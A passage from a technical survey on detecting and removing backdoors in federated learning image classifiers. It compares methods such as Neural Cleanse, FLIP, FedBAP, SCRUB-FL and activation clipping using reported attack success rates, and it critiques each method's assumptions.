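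A server could well know who the attacker is, because it can find out without looking at any updates. Cao and colleagues mention IP addresses and network behaviour as ways to find fake clients. The server could then retrain from scratch without the attacker, which requires only the attacker's identity. It could also return to an older global model, but only if it knew when the attack began, and it would lose everything honest clients had contributed since then. Asking clients to store their own updates wouldn't help much, because an attacker could hand over false ones.

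The methods that don't need the attacker's help depend on records that secure aggregation hides, while reversed training doesn't need those records but requires trusting the departing client. *Get Rid Of Your Trail* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2023) points out that attackers may want to erase a backdoor once it has served its purpose or if they fear discovery, so its disappearance doesn't show that the attacker has left. Unlearning requests can also be dangerous, since in *BadFU* (2025) the request activates the backdoor.

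## Can clients reconstruct an unknown trigger and unlearn it?

If nobody knows who planted a backdoor, the server can't subtract the attacker's updates. But a defender may still be able to reconstruct the trigger from the model, and even a rough copy of the trigger is enough to train the model to ignore it. Neural Cleanse does this for centrally trained models. In later methods, the search for the trigger is run by honest clients, who have the clean labelled images it requires.

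### Searching for a small patch

The search describes a trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which determines how much of that colour replaces the original. Stamping the trigger on an image $x$ produces

$$A(x,m,\Delta) = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta$$

For a pixel with a brightness of 0.2, a pattern value of 1 and a mask value of 0.5, the result is 0.6. For each class $y_t$, the defender then solves

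$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,\,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $X$ contains clean images and $f$ is the model. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model assigns the stamped images to $y_t$. The other term adds up the mask values and so favours small patches. Without it, the search could simply paste a bird over every picture. In the Neural Cleanse paper, Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the stamped images end up in the class.

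To decide whether one class's patch is unusually small, the defender uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the patch sizes from their own median:

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|\text{size}-\text{median size}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

Here are invented sizes for a model with five classes. The median is 64 and the MAD is 6.

| Class | Patch size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
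|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 60 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Bird | 16 | 48 | 5.40 |
| Car | 64 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Dog | 70 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Ship | 75 | 11 | 1.24 |

Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median. Here, that rule flags only "bird". All six of their backdoored models had an index above 3, and the clean counterparts stayed below 2. In a face recogniser with 1,283 people, however, the test also flagged 23 people the attacker had not targeted. This is close to the 29 or so who would fall that far below the median by chance if patch sizes followed a normal distribution.

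### Teaching the model to ignore the patch

To unlearn the trigger, the defender stamps it on clean images and trains the model on them with their correct labels. This adjusts individual weights, so it can work even when the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary features.

Wang and colleagues usually took a tenth of the training images, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of those and trained for a single pass. For a traffic-sign classifier, the ASR fell from 97.4% to 0.1% and clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. The ASR fell below 7% in all six models. When they repeated the training without stamping any images, the ASR stayed above 93% in the four models whose backdoors came from ordinary data poisoning, so the stamped images, rather than the extra training, removed those backdoors. The recovered trigger doesn't have to match the real one closely. For one face recogniser, the recovered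 patch was less than a third of the size of the real trigger, and the ASR still fell from 97% to 6%.

BAERASER, which Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, developed for centralised models, changes both steps. Several small generative networks produce a range of possible triggers instead of one patch per class. The defender then raises the model's loss for giving the attacker's label, instead of teaching it the right one:

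$$L = \alpha\big[\ell(\text{clean, correct label})-\ell(\text{stamped, attacker's label})\big]+\beta\sum_k\omega_k\,|\theta_k-\theta_k^0|$$

The last term penalises moving a weight $\theta_k$ away from its original value $\theta_k^0$. The penalty increases with $\omega_k$, which measures how strongly the weight affects the loss on clean images.

On CIFAR-10, BAERASER reduced the average ASR over nine attack settings from 99% to 8%, but clean accuracy fell from 84% to 75%. Fine-pruning reduced the ASR only to 54%. BAERASER's defender also had 2,500 labelled images, equal to 5% of the training set. Liu and colleagues took these images from the same test set they used for evaluation, so the results may slightly overstate how well the method works.

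The penalty's strength matters a lot. Against the strongest of the three attacks, a weak penalty left an ASR of 1% and a clean accuracy of 65%, while a strong one left 20% and 73%. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) found a similar problem with CLIP, a model that links images and text. Raising the loss worked well at first, but continuing for too long harmed the model. With reconstructed triggers, it often removed the backdoor but substantially reduced clean accuracy. Correct labels probably make training more stable because little loss is left to reduce once the model labels stamped cars as cars.

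*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats the search for a trigger and the repair of the model as a single minimax problem, in which the model learns to withstand the most harmful perturbation the search can find. This method also starts from a small clean dataset.

### How FLIP gives the work to clients

A server without clean data could try to reconstruct images from the model and use those for the search. But *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* warns that this might expose the very data that federated learning is meant to protect. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, have the clients search on their own images instead:

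1. The server sends the global model to the selected clients as usual.
2. Each honest client searches for small patches that make the model mistake one class for another.
3. The client stamps the patches on its own images, keeps the correct labels, and trains on these together with its ordinary images.
4. The server averages the updates, including the malicious ones.

FLIP makes the model less sensitive to small patches in general, which Zhang and colleagues call *hardening*. It doesn't use the outlier test or decide which class the attacker chose. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, too many to search thoroughly in every round, so when the server first selects a client, the client runs one rough search per target class and stores an estimate of how far apart the classes are. It then concentrates on pairs that seem far apart, where Zhang and colleagues see the most room for improvement. If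 the client has more than five images of each class in a pair, it searches in both directions. Otherwise it searches only from the class it has.

All of this happens during training, so it affects the global model only through the average of the clients' updates. Suppose each of six honest clients lowers a weight that the backdoor uses by 0.2, while each of four attackers raises it by 0.3. The changes cancel out. FLIP can therefore suppress a backdoor without removing it, and how well this works depends on how many honest clients take part and how large the attackers' changes are. The server needs only the sum of the updates, so FLIP should work with secure aggregation.

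The final step, *low-confidence rejection*, happens at inference. Hardening tends to lower the model's confidence in the attacker's label, so the system returns no prediction if the highest class probability is below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold to 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 0.4 for CIFAR-10.

### What FLIP achieved

The experiments used 100 clients with non-IID data (a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5) and a pixel trigger. Ten clients trained in each round, four of them malicious. In the *single-shot* attack, each attacker took part in only one round, while in the *continuous* attack, the attackers took part in every round after the model had converged. Zhang and colleagues used rejection only against the continuous attack. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent.

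| Setting | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot, no defence | 97.6 / 80.1 | 81.0 / 96.7 | 77.5 / 80.5 |
| Single-shot, FLIP | 96.1 / 0.1 | 78.2 / 3.2 | 73.4 / 7.8 |
| Continuous, no defence | 98.7 / 100 | 80.4 / 100 | 77.8 / 84.7 |
| Continuous, rejection only | 96.9 / 51.8 | 79.7 / 98.5 | 72.9 / 83.1 |
| Continuous, hardening only | 97.2 / 22.4 | 78.8 / 30.7 | 75.3 / 52.5 |
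| Continuous, full FLIP | 96.6 / 1.9 | 73.0 / 17.7 | 71.3 / 22.9 |

Hardening clearly weakens the backdoor, but under a continuous attack on CIFAR-10 the trigger still worked on the global model more than half the time. Most of the remaining improvement came from rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold. This protects users only if whoever runs the model applies the threshold, and a client running the model on its own phone may not. A higher threshold also rejects more ordinary images. On MNIST, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 halved an already low ASR but cut clean accuracy from 96.6% to 88.9%.

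Against the single-shot attack on CIFAR-10, seven of nine competing defences had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than FLIP, and five of those seven also had higher clean accuracy. FLIP's advantage is against the continuous attack, where eight of the nine left the ASR between 63% and 97%. Krum reduced it to 19%, but its clean accuracy was only 40%.

How well unlearning works depends on the quality of the recovered patches. In Zhang and colleagues' single-shot test on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed above 80% when clients trained with random patches. It fell to 7.8% with the recovered patches and to 2.6% with the attacker's real trigger, which also gave higher clean accuracy than the recovered patches.

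Zhang and colleagues also tried one adaptive attack, in which the attackers ran the same search and added the recovered patches to their poisoned images. The ASR did not rise much on any dataset, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 60%, about 11 points below its level under the ordinary continuous attack. The researchers consider the attack a failure, though an attacker who would be satisfied with degrading the model might consider it a success.

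### What the guarantee assumes

Zhang and colleagues describe FLIP as provable. Their proof covers a model with a single linear layer and two clients, one honest and one malicious. They prove that if the recovered trigger differs from the real one by no more than a certain amount at any pixel, the model's loss on backdoored images is at least as high with FLIP as without it.

The honest client can't check this condition, because it doesn't know the real trigger. A recovered patch that misses some of the trigger's pixels could easily violate it, even if training with that patch works well in practice.

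A higher loss doesn't guarantee a lower ASR either. If the model's probability for the attacker's label falls from 99% to 90%, the loss rises from 0.01 to 0.11, but the model still predicts that label. The image would also pass the 40% rejection threshold. For clean images, the proof gives an upper limit on how much the loss can rise, but it doesn't show that this limit is small.

In an experiment with this simple model on MNIST, FLIP reduced the ASR from about 64% to 5% and lowered clean accuracy by two to four points. This supports the theory in the setting it describes. For deep networks with many clients, the evidence for FLIP is only experimental.

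### Pooling the clients' masks

*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets clients combine what they find. Halfway through training, each client searches every class and keeps the smallest mask that works. The server averages these masks and rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. Each client then designs its own pattern within this shared mask to disturb the model's internal representation as much as possible, and trains on images stamped with the pattern but correctly labelled. The clients also report their loss on these images. When it falls, the server tells them to make the pattern stronger so that the training keeps having an effect.

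Yan and colleagues tested FedBAP and FLIP with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious. BadNets uses the classic fixed patch as its trigger, LP targets the layers a backdoor depends on most, and A3FL optimises its trigger to survive further training. The results are for CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, and the ASR is averaged over the last 20 rounds.

| Attack | No defence: clean accuracy / ASR | FLIP: clean accuracy / ASR | FedBAP: clean accuracy / ASR |
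|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 85.8% / 97.9% | 86.0% / 4.4% | 90.0% / 1.6% |
| LP | 75.0% / 91.3% | 74.7% / 8.6% | 78.6% / 2.3% |
| A3FL | 86.2% / 100% | 85.8% / 100% | 89.3% / 2.4% |

FLIP had no effect on A3FL. FedBAP did well against all three attacks and raised clean accuracy. Some of that gain may come from extra training, since clients train on the stamped images before their usual passes.

Reconstructing the trigger's colours seems to contribute little to FedBAP. When Yan and colleagues replaced the optimised pattern with a random one, the ASR under BadNets rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Without the strength adjustment, it was 97%, almost as high as with no defence. The step size for this adjustment also needs tuning. With 40% malicious clients, they used 1.5 against LP and 3 against A3FL, where smaller values let the backdoor return and 4 noticeably reduced clean accuracy. In practice,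 a defender would have to choose the step size without knowing the attack.

Pooling also lets malicious clients report false masks and losses. Suppose six honest clients assign a trigger pixel a mask value of 0.8 and four attackers send 0. The average is 0.48, which the server rounds down to 0, so the pixel disappears from the shared mask. Attackers could also report inflated losses to keep the server from strengthening the pattern. In FLIP, clients don't share their patches, so a false patch can affect other clients only through the attacker's update.

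### Triggers that the search misses

As Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected, the search covers only pixel triggers, not semantic ones such as the striped wall. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues make the same objection about triggers that change an image's whole style. Zhang and colleagues restrict FLIP to fixed patches and leave other triggers to future work.

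Large triggers can also defeat the outlier test. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in their traffic-sign test until its recovered patch was as big as those for clean classes. The outlier test failed once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for the face recogniser with 1,283 people. A person would easily notice such a trigger, but often nobody looks at the images a model receives.

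The test also fails if the attacker plants backdoors for many classes, since small patches are then no longer unusual. Wang and colleagues could no longer detect the backdoors reliably when more than eight of 43 traffic signs were affected. The search still recovered the triggers, and unlearning the patches for all 43 classes reduced the average ASR to 2.8%. This result supports FLIP's decision to harden the model without first identifying a target.

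If the backdoor has several triggers for the same class, the defender has to search repeatedly. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers in different positions, and a single search found only one of them. After three rounds of searching and unlearning, all nine had an attack success rate below 5%. If a trigger works only on one source class, the defender has to search every pair of classes. With 43 sign classes, that takes 1,806 searches instead of 43.

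### Natural features, missing classes and slow phones

Some small patches are real features of a class rather than triggers. If the smallest change that turns a horse into a deer is a pair of antlers, a client that stamps antlers on horses and labels them "horse" teaches the model to disregard a useful feature. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, unlearning the patches for falsely flagged classes lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. FLIP trains against such patches in every round, whether or not there is a backdoor, which may explain part of its four-to-seven-point drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10.

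A client can search for a trigger only with images from the classes it has. If it has only bird photographs, it can't discover that a patch makes the model classify other things as birds. If it has six photographs of cars, it may find a patch that works on those six and no others. Other clients with different data may make up for this. In Zhang and colleagues' single-shot tests on MNIST, FLIP kept the ASR below 2% for every α from 0.2 to 2, and the ASR was lowest for the most uneven data. But handwritten digits are an easy case, and the tests did not include the continuous attack.

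The search also takes time. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on a graphics card for the face recogniser, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 people. Stopping early on unpromising classes cut the total to 1.3 hours. For a larger face-recognition model, the full search could take 17 days. At 14.6 seconds each, ten classes would take about two and a half minutes and all 90 pairs about 22 minutes, which may be acceptable for a hospital's server. A phone would be much slower and would have to repeat the search each time it joined a training round, because the global model would have changed.

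## Can a server without clean data remove the backdoor?

In FLIP and FedBAP, the clients search for triggers. Repairing the finished model on the server alone would be simpler, but fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and FLAIN all need clean labelled images, which a federated server usually lacks. Several newer methods reportedly need very few or none.

### Four meanings of "data-free"

"Data-free" can mean at least four things. It may mean only that the server never sees the clients' data, which is true of almost every federated learning method. It may mean that the defender has a few clean images but not the training data, as when someone downloads a finished model. It may mean that the server has plenty of images but no labels it can trust, because the images are unlabelled or came from an image generator. In the strictest sense, it means that the server has no clean reference data, labelled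 or not.

The data a method needs affects who can use it. A group of hospitals could probably find 500 labelled scans, but the operator of a phone keyboard can't collect private messages.

To repair a model by training, the server needs inputs and a target output for each one. Clean labelled data supplies both. Without it, the targets often come from another model, which may also contain the backdoor.

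### How SCRUB-FL collects trigger-like images

Wehbi and colleagues' SCRUB-FL obtains the inputs from the clients without asking for their images. In each round, after ordinary training, every selected client looks for suspicious images in its own data and trains a small image generator on them. Only malicious clients hold images with the trigger, so the method depends on their devices to reveal the trigger.

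The client looks for suspicious images in two ways. For the *spectral score*, it runs all its images of one class through its model and records the output of an intermediate layer, which turns image $j$ into a list of numbers, $h_j$. It then finds the direction $v_1$ in which these lists vary most and measures how far along it each image lies:

$$s_j = (h_j-\bar h)^\top v_1$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average for the class. The client flags images that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The idea is that a trigger gives poisoned images a common feature, which shifts them all in the same direction, away from the other images.

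Suppose a malicious client has ten images labelled "bird", of which eight are real birds and two are cars with the trigger. If the birds score −1 and the cars score 4, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2. The threshold is therefore 3, and the client flags both cars.

In *activation clustering*, the client divides the images of each class into two groups by the neuron activity they cause and flags the smaller group. This always produces two groups, so honest clients also flag ordinary images. The client combines the images flagged by either test.

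The client then trains a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) on the flagged images. A GAN trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a discriminator, which tries to tell the generated images from real ones. After 20 passes over the flagged images, the client discards the discriminator and sends the generator to the server with its model update.

The server averages the generators' parameters as it averages the models. Averaging requires only sums, so SCRUB-FL could in principle work with secure aggregation. Secure aggregation would also hide the individual generators, which matters because a generator trained repeatedly on a few private images might reproduce some of them.

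### Training the model to be unsure

When training ends, the server uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 images. It then trains the model to give every class the same probability on these images and the correct label on clean ones. The combined loss is

$$L=\lambda_u\,\frac{1}{|X_g|}\sum_{x\in X_g}H\big(f(x),u\big)+\frac{1}{|X_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in X_{\text{ref}}}H\big(f(x),y\big)$$

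$X_g$ contains the generated images, $X_{\text{ref}}$ contains the clean images, $f$ is the model, $H$ is the cross-entropy, and $u$ is the uniform distribution. Wehbi and colleagues set $\lambda_u$ to 3 so that the clean images don't outweigh the unlearning, and they train for ten passes.

With ten classes, suppose the model gives a generated image a 99.1% probability of "bird" and 0.1% for each of the other classes. The cross-entropy with the uniform distribution is 6.22. It falls to its minimum, 2.30, when every class gets 10%. The server therefore doesn't need to know the attacker's label or the correct label for a blurry generated image. The server adjusts weights instead of deleting neurons, so it avoids the damage that pruning does when backdoor and ordinary features share neurons.

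The uniform target doesn't train the model to label a car with a trigger as a car. If the repaired model labelled such images at random, it would give the attacker's label 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The measured ASR is lower than that, so the model must give other labels more often than chance, but Wehbi and colleagues don't report how often it gives the correct one.

### How SCRUB-FL compares with other defences

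The experiments used 100 clients with non-IID data (a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5), and 20 of them trained in each round. Between 20% and 40% of the clients were malicious, and each poisoned 30% of its data with pixel triggers. The three kinds of attack used one trigger with one target label, several triggers each with a different target label, and several triggers that worked only in combination. The table gives averages over all nine settings.

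| Defence | Clean accuracy: CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy: GTSRB | ASR: CIFAR-10 | ASR: GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 81.67% | 96.18% | 98.39% | 99.08% |
| FLAME | 56.96% | 65.21% | 67.94% | 47.22% |
| FLTrust | 65.16% | 70.87% | 68.43% | 54.78% |
| Fine-pruning | 72.65% | 42.43% | 8.67% | 9.78% |
| Neural Cleanse | 66.98% | 37.26% | 12.70% | 8.62% |
| SCRUB-FL | 77.88% | 91.23% | 4.04% | 3.88% |

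FLAME and FLTrust act on the clients' updates during training. FLTrust weights each update by how well it agrees with clean data on the server. The other three defences repair the finished model. SCRUB-FL had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) and the highest clean accuracy of all the defences, although it lowered accuracy by about four percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on the traffic signs. Its results varied little with the number of attackers, and its ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed between 3.4% and 5.1% in all nine settings.

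The comparison with the other two repair methods is less convincing on the traffic signs. Wehbi and colleagues blame shared neurons for the collapse in accuracy, but they describe Neural Cleanse as unlearning a recovered trigger, which doesn't delete neurons either. In its original tests, Neural Cleanse lowered a traffic-sign classifier's accuracy by less than four points, whereas here accuracy fell by 59 points. The federated model may be harder to repair, or Neural Cleanse may have been poorly tuned.

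### Does the flagging step find the trigger?

The spectral test works in the small example because only two of the ten "birds" are fakes. If four were fakes, with the real birds scoring −2 and the fakes scoring 3, the threshold would rise to 3.67, so the client would flag nothing.

This could be a serious problem in the paper's own experiments. When CIFAR-10 is divided among 100 clients, each has an average of 500 training images, or about 50 per class. A malicious client that stamps 30% of its data and labels it all "bird" has 150 fake birds and only about 50 real ones. The smaller cluster would then contain the real birds, and the spectral test would tend to miss the fakes. With several target labels, each label gets fewer fakes, and a client with unusually many real birds would be an exception. But in the simplest attack, the generators may have learned mostly from ordinary images.

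If so, SCRUB-FL might lower the ASR partly by making the model less likely to predict "bird" for any input. Clean accuracy for each class would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only overall accuracy.

Wehbi and colleagues tested the two ways of flagging separately on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the nine settings, clustering alone gave a clean accuracy of 70.7% and an ASR of 5.8%, while spectral scores alone gave 77.0% and 5.3%. Using both gave 77.9% and 4.0%. The backdoor therefore largely disappeared whichever images the generators learned from. They did not test a server that trains on the clean images alone, or one that pairs them with generated images unrelated to the trigger, so it is unclear how much the trigger-like images contribute.

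### Clean images and cooperative attackers

SCRUB-FL's server uses 500 clean labelled images for the second part of the loss, so the method is not strictly data-free. These images came from the benchmark's test set, and there are nearly as many of them as the 600 that FLAIN's server needed for CIFAR-10. Wehbi and colleagues say in one place that the method works without any clean data at the server, but elsewhere they claim only that it needs no large clean dataset, which is more accurate. They list reducing its reliance on clean reference images as future work.

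The paper doesn't say whether these 500 images were left out of the final test. On CIFAR-10 they make up 5% of the test set, so including them could have raised clean accuracy by only about one percentage point. A bigger concern is that they closely resemble the evaluation images, which a real server's images might not.

The other strong assumption is that attackers may poison their data but will run the flagging and train the generator honestly. Wehbi and colleagues argue that a client can't see which images the software flags, and that cheating would risk exclusion from the federation. But the software runs on the attacker's device, and the server has no obvious way to check the result. An attacker could train its generator on clean images, so that the trigger never reaches the server.

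A malicious client could do more damage by scaling up its generator update, as in model replacement. If the averaged generator then produced images of ordinary ships, the server would train its own model to make low-confidence predictions on them. Wehbi and colleagues tested neither attack, and their malicious clients didn't scale up their model updates either.

### Capping unusually strong activations

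A server can also cap neurons' outputs, which doesn't require reconstructing the trigger. Suppose a neuron's output counts towards "bird" and never exceeds 2 on clean images, but reaches 9 when the trigger is present. If an image of a car with the trigger scores 5 for "car", the model labels it "bird", because 9 exceeds 5. With the neuron's output capped at 2, the model labels the image "car", and clean images are unaffected. This works even if the neuron also helps to recognise real birds, because the server doesn't remove it.

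The difficulty lies in choosing the caps. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, propose a method called MMAC, which they developed for centrally trained models. It looks for caps $Z$ that minimise

$$\underset{x,c}{\text{mean}}\big[\bar f_c(x;Z)-f_c(x)\big]^2+\lambda\,\underset{c}{\text{mean}}\,\max_{x'}\Big[\bar f_c(x';Z)-\max_{k\neq c}\bar f_k(x';Z)\Big]$$

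$f_c$ is the original model's score for class $c$, and $\bar f_c$ is the score with the caps. The first term keeps the capped model's scores close to the original ones on clean images. The second limits the *margin*, the lead of the top class over the runner-up, which was 4 in the example. A backdoor has to overcome everything in the picture that points to the correct class, so it tends to produce unusually large margins. To find the largest margins, the defender starts from random images and changes them to make the margin as large as possible. These images don't have to look realistic, so this step needs no data.

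The first term does need a little clean data. MMAC used 50 images for CIFAR-10, compared with 500 each for fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse in the same tests. The targets are the original model's scores, which are safe to use, as in distillation, as long as the images contain no trigger. The defender still needs labels, because it uses only correctly classified images and adjusts $\lambda$ to keep accuracy on them above a threshold such as 95%.

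The table compares the ASR with that of MMBM, an earlier method that penalises large activations directly, and MMDF, an extension that examines each input when the model is in use.

| Trigger | No defence | MMBM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Small patch, blended into the image | 95.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Warping of the whole image | 96.3% | 9.9% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
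| A different trigger for each image | 94.3% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| Trigger on correctly labelled training images | 94.1% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 99.3% | 81.8% | 26.2% | 0.5% |

MMAC lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 to 3.9 percentage points, with the largest loss on a model that had no backdoor. For every trigger except the chessboard, the repaired model correctly labeled at least 81% of the triggered images.

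The chessboard changes each pixel only slightly and raises the neurons' activity only a little above its normal level, so a cap removes less of it. The result also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points around the average of 26%. MMDF does much better. It compares the margins of the original and capped models on each image, and treats the image as triggered if capping reduces the margin far more than it does for clean images. It then either gives no answer or picks the capped model's best label other than the original answer. This protects only users who run both models and the test.

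### Replacing clean images with synthetic ones

*Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration* (Bi and Li, 2024) applies activation caps in federated learning without any real images. GPT-4 writes prompts, and the image generator DALL-E uses them to produce 10,000 images, divided evenly among the classes. The server uses these images both to combine the clients' models by distillation and to choose the caps. The defence replaces clean data with synthetic data, though Bi and Li call it data-free.

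The generated pictures may also be poisoned. An attacker who can tamper with the instructions to the generator could make it produce some pictures with a trigger and the wrong label. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2024) examines this threat. The attacker has to interfere only once and hardly needs to take part in the federated training. Honest clients all receive the backdoor from the server, so none of them stands out to a defence that looks for unusual clients.

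Bi and Li therefore choose the smallest caps that keep the global model's scores close to its scores without caps, instead of using the pictures' labels as training targets. During training, the server sends clients the model without the caps so that attackers can't adapt to them, and releases the caps only at the end. Because the weights stay the same, the backdoor may remain in them, and removing the caps could bring it back.

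Keeping the scores the same is risky if some pictures contain the trigger, because it rewards the capped model for preserving the backdoor on them. The rule for setting the strength of the caps has a similar weakness. It relaxes them if accuracy on the synthetic pictures drops too far, and this accuracy does depend on the labels. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 18% of all pictures had a trigger and the attacker's label (20% of those in nine of the ten classes). Completely removing the backdoor could therefore lower accuracy on the synthetic pictures by up to 18 percentage points, while Bi and Li allowed a drop of only 10.

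Even so, the caps worked fairly well against poisoned images. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results with ten clients. In the last three rows, two of the clients were malicious and planted the backdoor.

| Source of the backdoor | IID: ASR before / after | IID: accuracy lost | Non-IID: ASR before / after | Non-IID: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned synthetic pictures | 92.7% / 4.7% | 3.1 points | 90.4% / 19.2% | 0.2 points |
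| Clients, small patch | 96.5% / 29.3% | 3.5 points | 60.4% / 30.1% | 0.7 points |
| Clients, blended pattern | 90.0% / 41.3% | 6.8 points | 92.4% / 37.4% | 1.4 points |
| Clients, wave pattern | 85.4% / 22.4% | 6.4 points | 73.5% / 36.3% | 2.1 points |

Against backdoors planted by clients, the trigger still worked between 22% and 41% of the time, which is a clear improvement but far from a complete repair. Using only 50 real images, MMAC did much better against similar patches. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that real images are the reason, but synthetic images evidently don't guarantee good caps.

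Images from a general image generator are also most useful for everyday objects. DALL-E can draw cars and birds, but it may not draw a convincing scan of a rare disease. Bi and Li tested their method only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Distilling from models that pass a filter

A server with unlabelled images can use other models' outputs as targets. Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, do this in every round, with the clients' own models as teachers. Because some of these models are malicious, the server filters them before distillation:

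1. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's model and the current global model, a single number that reflects whether their parameters point in the same direction.
2. It groups the clients by this number and keeps the group with the highest average similarity.
3. Within this group, it takes the median of each parameter and discards models that are unusually far from the result.
4. It averages the remaining models to create a student and trains it to match their averaged outputs on the unlabelled images.

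The server also averages the student's weights over this training to stabilize the result. Clients outside the chosen group don't receive the new global model and keep training their own. This makes it harder for attackers to adapt, but an honest client excluded by mistake also falls behind, so its model may differ even more from the global one in the next round.

The filter doesn't require an honest majority, because the server chooses the most similar group, not the largest. Alharbi and colleagues tested it with 30 clients, of which 20%, 40% or 60% were malicious. They report clean accuracy above 80% and an ASR below 17% across five attacks, including one designed to survive distillation.

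Removing parts of the method showed that filtering keeps the backdoor out, while distillation mainly restores accuracy on non-IID data. Without distillation, the ASR stayed low but accuracy was about 20% lower. With distillation but no filter, the defence worked reasonably well when 20% of the clients were malicious, but weakened sharply at 40% and failed at 60%.

In Wu and colleagues' unlearning method, a backdoored teacher could safely repair the student because the server had already subtracted the attacker's updates from it. Without the filter, Alharbi and colleagues' student instead starts as an average of all the clients' models, including the malicious ones, and clean images do little to remove a backdoor it already has.

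The filter's minimum group size is puzzling. It is set to max(2, ⌈0.2$N$ − $r$⌉), where $N$ is the number of clients and $r$ is the round, counted from 0. With 30 clients, the minimum falls from six to two by the fifth round and stays there. Yet in a separate test, a fixed minimum of two led to a high ASR. Either the larger minimum in the first four rounds matters a great deal, or the experiments used a different formula.

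The server held many unlabelled images, equal to 16% of the training data, which would be 8,000 photographs for CIFAR-10. They came from the same benchmark as the clients' data, so the tests don't show how well public images from elsewhere would work. The server also has to see every client's model, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

A server can also combine distillation with generated images. *ADFL* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence it calls adversarial distillation. Wehbi and colleagues describe what appears to be this method, though their citation number points to a different paper. In their account, the server trains a GAN to produce images that reflect the backdoor, a clean reference model relabels them, and distillation then removes the backdoor, but the server needs labelled clean data. If this description is right, a server that generates its own images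 still needs a trustworthy source of labels.

### Which methods need no clean data at all?

The table shows where each repair method gets its inputs and targets, and how it is meant to keep a backdoored model from passing on the backdoor.

| Method | Inputs | Target outputs | Protection against a backdoored source | Real clean data on the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB-FL | Images from the clients' generators, plus clean images | Uniform for generated images, correct labels for clean ones | No model supplies the targets | 500 labelled images |
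| MMAC | Clean images, plus images optimised from random starting points | The original model's scores | The clean images contain no trigger, and the caps limit the margin | 50 labelled images for CIFAR-10 |
| Bi and Li's caps | 10,000 synthetic pictures | The global model's scores without caps | Small caps on activations | None |
| Robust distillation | Unlabelled images | Averaged outputs of selected client models | A filter on the client models | 16% as many images as the training set, without labels |

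Only Bi and Li's method needs no real clean data, and it tolerates some poisoned images. However, it relies on an outside image generator that can produce images of the right classes, and it was the least effective of the four methods against backdoors planted by clients.

*FilterFL* (2023) comes closer to working strictly without clean data, because it uses no auxiliary data. A GAN extracts one sample per class that reflects backdoor knowledge, and the server excludes any client model that confidently assigns such a sample to its target class. This keeps poisoned models out of the average but doesn't repair a global model that already has a backdoor, and it requires access to individual client models.

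A server therefore can't use any of these methods as published if it has no images, can't generate suitable ones and sees only the sum of the updates. It can still add noise to the average, which requires no data but only reduces how long a backdoor lasts. Alternatively, it can leave the repair to the clients, who have the data.

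## Does a cleaned model stay clean?

Deployed federated models usually keep training after a repair, so a low attack success rate (ASR) right after the repair may not last. Attackers who are still enrolled can plant the backdoor again, and further training can restore a backdoor that the repair only weakened. An ordinary event, such as a client's request to delete data, can also activate a backdoor that no test had revealed.

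### Attackers who are still enrolled

Malicious clients probably restored part of the backdoor while fine-tuning Wu and colleagues' pruned CIFAR-10 model. A server can filter out suspicious updates during such training, but some poisoned updates will get through. Over many rounds, they cause the backdoor leakage that *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* describes.

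Suppose the server selects 50 clients per round, 3% of them are malicious, and a filter removes 90% of the malicious updates. About 15 poisoned updates get through in 100 rounds, and about 1,800 in 12,000 rounds. Honest training makes a backdoor fade, but the poisoned updates that get through keep renewing it.

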